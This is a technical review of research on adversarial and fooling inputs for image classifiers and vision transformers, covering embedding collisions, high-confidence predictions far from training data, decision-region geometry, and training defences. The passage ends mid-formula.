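Many systems use a large pretrained network to turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and pass the embedding to a smaller program. If two images have the same embedding, every program that receives only the embedding will treat them identically. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) searched for such pairs in ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and other kinds of data in a shared space. Its vision transformer turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

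Their search runs in the opposite direction from Level Set Traversal. It starts with the picture that the final image should resemble and changes it until its embedding matches that of a different image. If f(x) is the embedding of x, the search minimises

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(x_target)‖²

by gradient descent on the pixels. In a typical case, this took 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. The changes were too small to notice, yet the embedding became nearly identical to the target's. In one set of examples, pictures of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower all had almost the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a fish, and ImageBind classified them accordingly. The search also worked on several other transformers, including Swin and BEiT.

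Salman and colleagues explain the matches partly by the many directions in which the embedding doesn't change. There must be at least 149,504 of these at any point. But they also found that the embedding changed about 10,000 times faster along the path of the search than in the insensitive directions. This suggests that the search finds two distant images with similar embeddings by altering one of them in the directions that affect its embedding most, as an ordinary attack does, rather than by following a level set from one to the other.

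Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, examined where in the network the match arises. They made 500 such images for a transformer with 12 layers and compared the activations that summarise the whole picture. In the first three layers, these activations were close to those of the starting picture. They drifted away in the middle layers and moved sharply towards the target's in the last three. The early layers evidently represent what the picture looks like, and the later layers lose this information.

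Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, applied the search to medical photographs of retinas, blood cells and skin, and limited how much each pixel could change. The changed images were classified under the target's correct label in 73% to 85.5% of cases. Their embeddings matched the target's less closely than in the earlier examples, with an average similarity between 0.77 and 0.93, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

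The reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical difference of 0.4 to 2 brightness levels from the starting picture. The difference from the target was about 50 to 60 levels for blood cells and skin, but only about 10 for retinas, because photographs of different retinas look very similar.

### Far from the original, close to other data

In most of these experiments, the final image closely resembles a real image of another class. A picture of a dog that a network labels "goose" is far from the goose photograph it started from, and a person will see at once that the label is wrong. This makes it clearer evidence of a mistake than static, for which no label is right. But the picture differs from a real photograph of a dog by two brightness levels, so it isn't visibly far from the training data and is much closer to it than Borji's static. It therefore can't show how networks behave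 in parts of the input space with no photographs nearby.

The midpoints of the straight paths are somewhat less natural, since few photographs look like a double exposure, but they are still mixtures of two real images. The clearest exception comes from Salman and colleagues, who also started their search from random pixels. The resulting image still looked like noise, but its embedding matched a photograph's. They give one example and don't report how often this works.

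## Are such inputs found throughout input space?

Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "distributed extensively in the sample space", meaning the input space, and are not confined to the neighbourhood of real data. This could mean any of four things:

1. **Existence.** Some inputs far from every photograph get a class's label with high confidence.
2. **Reach.** A search can find such inputs from many starting points, including ones unrelated to the class.
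3. **Connection.** Small steps lead from any one of them to any other without a change of label.
4. **Volume.** They fill much of the space, so an input picked at random would often be one.

Nie and colleagues started every search from a photograph that the network already labelled correctly. Their successes support the claims that such inputs exist and that a search can reach them from that kind of starting point. They don't show whether a search would also succeed from noise or from a photograph of another class. The success rates cover only the final image, so they don't show whether the label held at every step, which would be needed to establish a connection to the original photograph. They also give no evidence about volume, because a gradient search can find such inputs even if they are rare.

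Nie and colleagues also plotted the network's high-level activations in two dimensions, using the projection method t-SNE. The far examples overlapped with the original photographs more than ordinary adversarial examples did. This suggests that the network represents the far examples and the photographs similarly, but it doesn't show how the far examples are distributed among all possible images.

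### Most of the space is far from any photograph

If pixel values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two of them averages 1/6, so two random images with d values each are about √(d/6) apart. That distance is 22.6 for images the size of CIFAR-10's and 158 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

Almost all of input space is far from the training photographs. If a pixel value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its squared difference from a fixed value averages at least 1/12, with the minimum at mid-grey. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a random image of that size is almost always at a Euclidean distance of about 16 or more from any given photograph. Balls of radius 13 around all 50,000 training images would together fill less than one part in 10^38 of input space.

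The ten decision regions of a CIFAR-10 classifier fill the input cube, so at least one must cover a tenth of the volume or more, and nearly all of that volume is far from any photograph. Distant inputs with that region's label are therefore to be expected. The argument doesn't extend to every class, since the other nine regions could in principle contain only inputs close to their classes' photographs. It also doesn't show that the classifier is confident about distant inputs, because the most probable of ten labels can have a probability of only 11%.

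Borji's main ImageNet examples were at a distance of about 61 from their originals, which is far by the standards of ordinary attacks. By the same arithmetic, a random image of their size is almost always about 112 or more from any photograph, so the examples are still closer to their originals than nearly all of input space is.

### What do networks make of random noise?

Random sampling is the most direct way to test how much of input space these inputs fill. Goodfellow and colleagues gave classifiers images of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every pixel. They used 10,000 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

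| Classifier | Dataset | Errors on noise (%) | Average confidence on errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35 | 92.8 |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | MNIST | 68 | 87.9 |
| Softmax regression, a linear classifier | MNIST | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0 | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 84.4 |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only near points it has learned, which explains why noise didn't fool it.

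Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that these models process almost every randomly selected input incorrectly. But the noise was not a fair sample of valid images. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and about two thirds of the noise values fell outside that range. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so the noise had roughly twice their contrast. Linear models become more confident further from the data, so the figures may overstate how much of the valid input space gets a confident label.

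Other networks were less confident on noise. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested networks trained to resist ordinary attacks. Average confidence on unaltered Gaussian noise was 92% for an MNIST network, 52% for a CIFAR-10 network and 41% for an ImageNet network. Whether confident regions fill much of the input space evidently depends on the network and the kind of noise.

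How common such inputs are also depends on the class. Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network confidently labelled about 930 noise images, classifying 49.7% of them as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. The frog region may well be huge, but the truck region was too small for any of these images to land in it. On MNIST, 45.3% of the noise images that fooled the network were classified as fives and none as eights.

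The truck region was nevertheless easy to reach. When Goodfellow and colleagues took a single gradient step from a noise image towards a chosen class, they succeeded every time for trucks and frogs. The success rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%, and averaged 75.3% over all ten classes. Inputs that are almost impossible to find by chance can therefore be one step away from nearly every starting point.

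Training can also make such inputs rare without making them hard to reach. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without any loss of accuracy on real images, but a gradient step from the noise still produced an error.

These tests can't detect very small regions. If none of 10,000 random images gets a confident "truck" label, the confident "truck" region probably covers less than 0.03% of the sampled space, but it could cover any smaller share, including zero. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) doesn't solve this problem, because it considers the space of all possible inputs but measures the boundary between regions, not the confident regions themselves.

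### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues looked for inputs of every class without starting from a photograph. Their evolutionary algorithm searched for images of all the classes at once, and a mutated image replaced the current best image in any class where it scored higher.

They represented images in two ways. A direct encoding stored each pixel value separately, and its images started as uniform noise. An indirect encoding stored a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so its images tend to have symmetry and repetition. They targeted LeNet, trained on MNIST, and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

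| Dataset | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99 |
| MNIST | Indirect | 200 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.1 |

On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, at least partly because the search was weak. Nguyen and colleagues also followed gradients from an almost featureless image, the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, and produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. A gradient gives a useful direction for changing all of the almost 200,000 pixel values at once, whereas random mutation has to find useful changes by chance.

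Separate runs with the indirect encoding produced different-looking images for the same class, so each class has many kinds of false positive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier, which only has to separate the classes, may give each one a much larger area of input space than its training examples occupy. Their experiments fit this idea but don't measure the area. The indirectly encoded images are also unusual, because almost no random image has stripes or repeated shapes.

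These regular patterns transferred better than far adversarial examples do. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of them, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on 17% to 21%. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against the average output of three different networks and reached at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Several networks can therefore make the same confident mistake on an image, although patterned images may contain class features that static lacks.

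Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the false positives by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. On MNIST, this did not help. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still produced new ones with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

The ImageNet network had apparently learned to detect the style of the images, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same indirect encoding into the fooling class. This makes a search that uses that encoding much less successful, but a gradient search produces a different kind of image and might still find inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

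### Starting from unrelated images

Sehwag and colleagues tested more systematically how widely such inputs are spread. They took images that belonged to none of a network's classes, chose a target class, and searched for a small change that would make the network assign that class. One reason they limited the change was to measure this spread. If a small change works for nearly every starting image, then those images are rarely far from a successful input.

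Sehwag and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, starting from either related or unrelated images. Success rates varied more on an adversarially trained network. The table gives these rates for a randomly chosen target class and for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Starting images | Success, random target (%) | Average confidence on successes (%) | Success, least likely target (%) |
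|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 81 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 44.9 | 78 | 4.9 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3 | 80 | 12.2 |
| VOC12, another photograph collection | 54.9 | 79 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9 | 86 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | 5.1 | 60 | 0 |

Attacks that started from noise could reach most classes, but rarely the least likely one. If they had always succeeded for every other class, the success rate for random targets would have been about 90%, close to the 87.9% observed. Attacks that started from handwritten digits did poorly for any target, so distance from the training data doesn't by itself make classes easier to reach. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the structure of the digits explains the poor results.

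This is good evidence that such inputs are widespread in the input space of an ordinary network. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* supports the same conclusion near real data. It found that decision boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces.

A class can be a small change away from almost every input and still fill very little of input space. Suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-10-sized image "bright" if its pixel values average more than 0.52. The average for a random image is 0.5, give or take 0.005, so only about one random image in 16,000 is bright. Yet raising every pixel value by up to 8/255 makes about 98% of random images bright. As in the fast gradient sign method, thousands of small changes add up, while random variations mostly cancel.

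### Searching in random slices

An ordinary attack can change an image in any direction. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, asked how few directions a search needs if it has to take them at random. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a training image that does not belong to the target class.
2. Choose d random directions, all at right angles to one another. For CIFAR-10, each direction is a pattern of static with 3,072 values.
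3. Allow the image to change only by adding multiples of these d patterns.
4. Use gradients to find the multiples that give the highest confidence in the target class.
5. Repeat with new images and directions, and with larger values of d, until the confidence typically reaches 50%.

In a space with D dimensions, two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In a three-dimensional room, for example, a line and a plane generally meet because 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines generally miss each other because 1 + 1 is less than 3. So if random slices with d dimensions reliably hit a class's confident region, that region behaves as if it had at least D − d dimensions.

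For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach a confident region for every class. Fort and colleagues therefore give each region an effective dimension of more than 3,000 out of 3,072. By the same measure, the images of one class have a dimension of only about 4.5, and two other measures put the data's dimension at about 98 and 260.

#### From flat subspaces to curved regions

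Decision regions are not flat, so the argument needs a more general notion of dimension. Fort and colleagues project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, which records the directions in which the region lies. Call this set of directions S. Its Gaussian width is

w(S) = E[ max_{x ∈ S} g · x ]

Here g is a random vector with Gaussian entries, and E is the average over many such vectors. For each g, the formula finds the direction in S most closely aligned with g. A set that spreads out in many directions contains a good match for almost any g, so its width is large. The effective dimension is w², which is about n for a flat n-dimensional subspace, as it should be.

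A result called Gordon's escape through a mesh theorem links the width to the search. If w is smaller than √(D − d), a random slice with d dimensions misses the region with a probability of at least

1 − 3.5 · exp( −(√(D − d) − w)² / 18 )

Slices would almost always miss a region whose width is well below √(D − d), so a region they reliably hit must have w² close to D − d or larger. Fort and colleagues treat this threshold as exact, but the formula strictly gives a looser bound. If half of all 72-dimensional slices hit a region, the formula guarantees only that its effective dimension is at least about 2,390, which is still most of the space's dimensions and far more than the data have.

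#### What the dimension does and doesn't measure

Fort and colleagues found high dimensions for a small convolutional network, wider ResNets and a vision transformer, and similar values when they retrained the same network from new starting weights. They also report that drawing the starting images from other distributions had no effect. Slices that could change only individual pixels needed somewhat more dimensions, but the difference was small relative to 3,072.

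Better classifiers generally had regions of higher dimension. The dimension rose with network width and with the size of the training set, which ranged from 250 to 50,000 images. It fell when Fort and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which forced the network to memorise them. Networks with higher-dimensional regions also performed better on noisy and distorted photographs, so a region that random slices hit easily is not a sign of poor training.

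Ensembles were the exception. When Fort and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several networks, accuracy rose but the dimension fell. For small ensembles, the number of random directions needed to find a confident input grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as expected if their confident regions were oriented independently. This may help explain why far adversarial examples transfer so poorly. It also tentatively suggests that networks share many confident inputs, since a few dozen extra directions out of 3,072 are enough to find them. However, an average probability of 50% doesn't require every network in the ensemble to agree.

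A region with a high effective dimension can still fill very little of input space. Suppose the brightness classifier instead has a threshold of 0.6. The bright region then contains less than one part in 10^80 of the cube. But if pixel values have no limits, a random line through almost any starting image crosses the region, because average brightness rises without end in one direction along the line. The method would therefore need only one random direction and would give an effective dimension of 3,071. Fort and colleagues describe no limit on pixel values in their search, so some of the inputs it found may not have been valid images.

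The inputs may not be far from the starting photographs, either. The method counts any hit, even one close enough to the start to be an ordinary adversarial example. In a slice with 60 random dimensions, the gradient's projection has about √(60/3072), or 14%, of its full length, so a search needs a change roughly seven times as long as an unrestricted attack does. If the unrestricted attack needs an L2 change of 0.5, the search in the slice needs about 3.6, much less than the 16 or more that separates a photograph from random static. High effective dimension is therefore strong evidence that confident regions can be reached from photographs of other classes, but weaker evidence about the parts of the space far from any photograph.

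### Are the inputs connected?

Vrabel and colleagues tried to join pairs of images of the same class by paths along which GoogLeNet stays confident. They began with the straight line between two photographs and found the point of highest loss on it, which they call the barrier. They then used gradients to lower the loss at that point, moving it only at right angles to the line. The point looked almost the same after the move, and the new path connected it to each photograph with a straight segment.

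In their ImageNet examples, one such detour kept the loss below 0.001 along the path, meaning a confidence of at least 99.9%. Where a smaller barrier remained, they repeated the procedure on that segment. They report always finding a low-loss path between the inputs they tested.

Vrabel and colleagues compared straight lines between 5,000 pairs of real photographs of the same class with straight lines between 5,000 pairs in which one image was an ordinary adversarial example made from another class. The median barrier was 1.79 for the real pairs and 5.99 for the mixed pairs. At the worst point on a typical line, confidence was 17% for real pairs and 0.25% for mixed pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that a straight line to an adversarial image tends to cross a steep barrier. In the example that Vrabel and colleagues worked through, several detours avoided the barrier, but their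 5,000-pair comparison measured only straight lines, so it doesn't show how often detours avoid it.

In an example further from real data, Vrabel and colleagues started from noise and generated two images that GoogLeNet assigned to the same class with almost no loss. One looked partly like a golf ball, while the other contained only fine patterns with no obvious meaning. A path with a single detour connected them. Pairs like this are needed to support a claim about the whole input space, but one pair is little evidence for it.

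#### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that connections of this kind come from high-dimensional geometry and arise even without training. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network, the chance that two random inputs with similar outputs are connected approaches 1 as the input dimension grows.

The argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid join up into paths. On a two-dimensional grid, each cell has four neighbours, and long paths appear once about 59% of the cells are full. In higher dimensions, cells have more neighbours, so the required share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension. A cell in a grid with 3,072 dimensions has 6,144 neighbours. If each has a 1% chance of being full, about 61 will be, so a path has many ways to continue.

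To apply this to a network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes within each one. A cube counts as full if its output falls in the same narrow range as the two inputs' outputs. A chain of full cubes then gives a path between the two inputs.

Vrabel and colleagues prove only the first step, that sufficiently small cubes exist. They do this by showing that an untrained network is almost always Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit to how fast its output can change as the input changes. The rest of the argument assumes that the outputs of different cubes are independent. They call this assumption unrealistic, and it is hard to reconcile with the continuity they prove, because neighbouring cubes must have similar outputs. They expect this similarity to make paths more likely, but haven't proved it.

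Their experiment with untrained networks is also limited. On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-sized inputs, they joined two generated images by a four-segment path with a loss below 0.001. On an untrained GoogLeNet, which takes much larger images, they found no suitable inputs to connect. A test on these larger inputs would matter most, because the conjecture is about what happens as the dimension grows.

#### Filling in loops

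A region can be connected and still have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface that stayed within the class. Where a point on the surface had the wrong label, their algorithm moved it back into the region and split the surrounding patch into smaller ones.

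They built 1,000 loops for each of six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and filled all 6,000. The first, simple surface was enough for between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops, depending on the network, and the rest needed corrections. As a control, they ran the procedure on a region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill loops around the hole, except when the hole was smaller than the test's resolution.

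The test checks a finite set of points, so the label could change between them, but large gaps in the surface are unlikely because the default resolution was half a brightness level per pixel. Swaminathan and Akgün, like Fort and colleagues, did not restrict the search to valid pixel values.

Training made loops easier to fill. The algorithm filled all 2,000 loops in two trained CIFAR-100 networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in two randomly initialised ones before it reached its limit. Swaminathan and Akgün first had to adjust the outputs of the untrained networks. Without the adjustment, such a network gives almost every input the same label, so one region covers nearly the whole input space before the network has learned anything about the class.

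All of the ImageNet loops had real photographs at their corners. The loops show that photographs with the same label belong to a region without detectable holes, but not that images of static far from the photographs belong to the same region when they get that label. Running the same procedure with far adversarial examples at some of the corners would test this.

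## Why are networks confident far from their training data?

A network trained on photographs has learned nothing about static, so any confidence it has on static comes from extending functions it fitted to photographs. For the most common kind of network, a theorem describes how these functions behave far from the training data.

### A patchwork of linear functions

Most convolutional networks have a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between their layers. It returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). While the input to every unit stays on the same side of zero, the whole network multiplies the pixel values by fixed weights and adds constants. When the input to a unit crosses zero, those weights and constants change. The network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear function in each.

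A score that depends on a single number x shows how this works:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2) + 3 · ReLU(x − 5)

The score rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to 2, falls with slope −1 from 2 to 5, and rises with slope 2 after 5. In a two-class problem, the confidence in the first class is 88% at x = 2, 27% at x = 5 and 99.99% at x = 10. The score has no bends after x = 5, so it keeps rising forever. If all the training data lay between 0 and 5, no training example would have tested the score beyond 5.

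### Following a ray outwards

Multiplying every value of an input x by a growing number α moves x away from the origin in a straight line. For images, the origin is usually the all-black image. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every x, a ReLU network's confidence in some class k tends to 1 as α grows.

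The theorem covers ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with average or max pooling. It has one further condition, which is that no two classes have identical weights within any piece. The proof has three steps:

1. The ray ends up in one piece for good. Each piece is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a piece can't re-enter it. There are finitely many pieces, so the ray must eventually stay in one.
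2. In this last piece, the logit of class i is α(v_i · x) + a_i, where v_i holds the weights for that class and a_i is a constant. Let k be the class with the largest v_i · x. Its lead over class i is α(v_k − v_i) · x + a_k − a_i, which grows in proportion to α.
3. The confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠k} exp(−lead over i)). As every lead grows, the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence tends to 1.

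The condition on the weights ensures that no two classes tie throughout a piece. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The phrase "almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_i · x.

Suppose two classes have equal logits at the start of a ray, and the gap then grows by 0.05 per unit of L2 distance.

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence (%) |
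|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 1 | 73.1 |
| 55.4 | 2.77 | 94.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 99.995 |

If all the logits were divided by 10 before the softmax step, a common way to make a network less confident, the network would still reach 99.3% confidence, only at a distance of 1,000. Hein and colleagues point out that neither this correction nor letting the network reject uncertain inputs can remove the problem.

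The network ends up predicting the class whose logit rises fastest in the last linear piece, which need not be the original class. For example, it could confidently label a dog image "frog" after the image is brightened enough. The theorem therefore guarantees confident predictions far from the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples of a chosen class exist there.

Other networks extrapolate in similar ways. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that very wide, fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, by training 15 small networks to compute x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit levels off on one side, but the outputs of 14 networks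 kept growing in both directions because those networks combined units that level off on opposite sides.

Some classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, an RBF network made no confident errors on noise.

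### Inside the pixel range

Images never reach the theorem's limit, because pixel values are bounded. A ray from the black corner of the CIFAR-10 cube is at most 55.4 long, so the confidence in the example above could reach 94.1% but not 99.3%. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, add that magnifying an example is the obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram, but not among images. They ask whether a brightened digit should count as an outlier.

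Hein and colleagues showed experimentally that the idea behind the theorem can still produce confident labels for valid images. They multiplied uniform noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, the normally trained network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

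These images are unusual, however, because multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of their values above the maximum. Clipping makes those values fully bright, so the images are nearly white with scattered darker specks. The theorem also doesn't explain why the confidence persisted after clipping.

Far adversarial examples inside the pixel range have a different explanation, which is that gradient search finds the directions in which the logits change fastest. Suppose that the gap between two logits changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance within one linear piece. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so moving 16 units that way typically changes the gap by only about 16 × 0.5/√3072, or 0.14. Moving the same distance along the gradient changes it by 8, which is enough to raise the confidence from 50% to 99.97%. A real attack crosses many linear pieces,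 but it recalculates the gradient after every step.

### Drift towards an average answer

Networks often become less confident on unusual inputs that nobody has optimised. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on such inputs move towards a constant. This constant is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%.

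Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The unusual inputs included blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects and product reviews by new users. They measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant answer. The researchers compared each prediction with the constant answer before averaging, so confident predictions for different classes can't have cancelled out to produce this result.

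The text result is weaker evidence than the others. Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, to exaggerate the difference from the training data. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have moved the predictions towards the average.

Kang and colleagues propose that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few combinations of features. Unusual inputs fit these combinations poorly, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they removed the signal at a late layer, the biases alone gave roughly the optimal constant solution.

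A constant prediction can still be confident. If 90% of the training images showed cats, the best constant prediction would be 90% "cat". *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for models that classify rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. Under an assumption about how the model's attention behaves far from the data, the model gives all very distant rows the same prediction, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this prediction has low confidence.

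### How both findings can hold

Rocha and colleagues conclude that the theorem and the drift are both correct, each in its own setting. They point out that softmax outputs can't grow without limit, and restrict their claim about growing outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the theorem is about softmax classifiers, whose probabilities can still get arbitrarily close to 1.

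A better explanation is that inputs can become unusual in different ways. Pearce and colleagues give a simplified formula for a classifier with K classes:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here s is the strength of the final-layer activations, measured by their L2 length, and c is their familiarity, the cosine of the angle between them and the weights of the best-matching class. The formula assumes that the classes' weights are evenly spread out. For ten classes, it gives:

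| Input | Strength s | Familiarity c | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 10 | 0.9 | 99.96 |
| Weak but familiar features | 3 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Weak and unfamiliar features | 3 | 0.4 | 34 |
| The same unfamiliar features, ten times stronger | 30 | 0.4 | 99.9998 |

An unfamiliar photograph tends to lower both quantities, which produces the drift. Moving outwards along a ray increases the strength without limit, so confidence approaches 1 even though the features are unfamiliar. A gradient attack can raise either quantity without leaving the pixel range.

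Kang and colleagues found the expected exception when they attacked an MNIST network with FGSM. The attacked digits were more unusual than the originals, yet they produced stronger activations and predictions further from the constant answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the activations with the network's weights. They also prove, for a simplified deep ReLU network, that an unusual input can keep a strong signal only if its activations retain a component along one direction in each layer. Random inputs usually won't meet this condition, but a gradient search can look for inputs that do.

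This is indirect evidence about far adversarial examples, because FGSM produced ordinary ones. Measuring activation strength at every step of a far attack would be a more direct test.

Unoptimised inputs don't always cause the drift either. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the average, but adding scattered noisy pixels moved them away from it, towards older ages. They suspect the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

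Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then tested it on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained features that resembled the digits. This supports the view that networks filter for familiar features, although 81 black or white pixels allow far fewer strange patterns than a photograph does.

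Pearce and colleagues also asked why confidence sometimes fails to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on each of five datasets, confidence separated the two with an average AUROC of 88.4%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall from 100% mainly to confident extrapolation, and 7.4 points to unfamiliar images that produced the same final activations as familiar ones. The 7.4-point figure is an upper estimate because it includes any errors in their model of the familiar activations. Still, it suggests that a network may be confident about an unfamiliar image because its final activations don't reflect what makes the image different, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' account of excessive invariance.

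### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two methods for training image classifiers. Confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for high confidence in any class on those images. Adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET) first searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, then applies the penalty there. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

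The noise consisted of random pixels and shuffled training images, both blurred and then restored to full contrast. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent:

| Images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other objects | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
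| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Worst-case points near noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |

The normally trained network was less confident on noise than on test images, but its confidence was still far above the 10% that a complete drift to the average would give. CEDA removed the high confidence on noise itself, but not at all nearby points. ACET removed most of the remaining confident points without reducing accuracy on the test images.

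Neither method made the CIFAR-10 network less confident about unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100. ACET also leaves the architecture unchanged, so the theorem still applies. Hein and colleagues could still make ACET networks 99.9% confident by multiplying noise by a large enough factor. After they returned the pixel values to the valid range, the SVHN network was still more than 95% confident on half of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 3.4%. The images for the SVHN network were probably almost entirely white, unlike the noise used in training.

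Another weakness is that ACET relies on a search to find the worst points, and a stronger search might find others. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) therefore trains networks with a proven upper limit on confidence around unfamiliar images. This came at a cost, with an accuracy of only about 91% on CIFAR-10. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the cost by combining a normal classifier with a separate network that estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the task:

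p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If q is provably at most 0.2 everywhere near an image, a ten-class model's confidence there can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%. The separate network's last layer has only negative weights, so stronger activations can't raise q. This prevents the model's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data.

The local guarantee covers small changes to images unlike the training data. A far attack starts from a photograph similar to the training data and makes large changes, so it may still produce static that the network classifies with high confidence.

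### An added class that wins far away

Adding a "none of these" class doesn't escape the theorem by itself, because another class's logit may still rise faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this with a method called PreLoad. The logit of their added class depends on the squares of the final-layer activations h_j:

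z_none = Σ_j w_j · h_j² + b, with every w_j > 0

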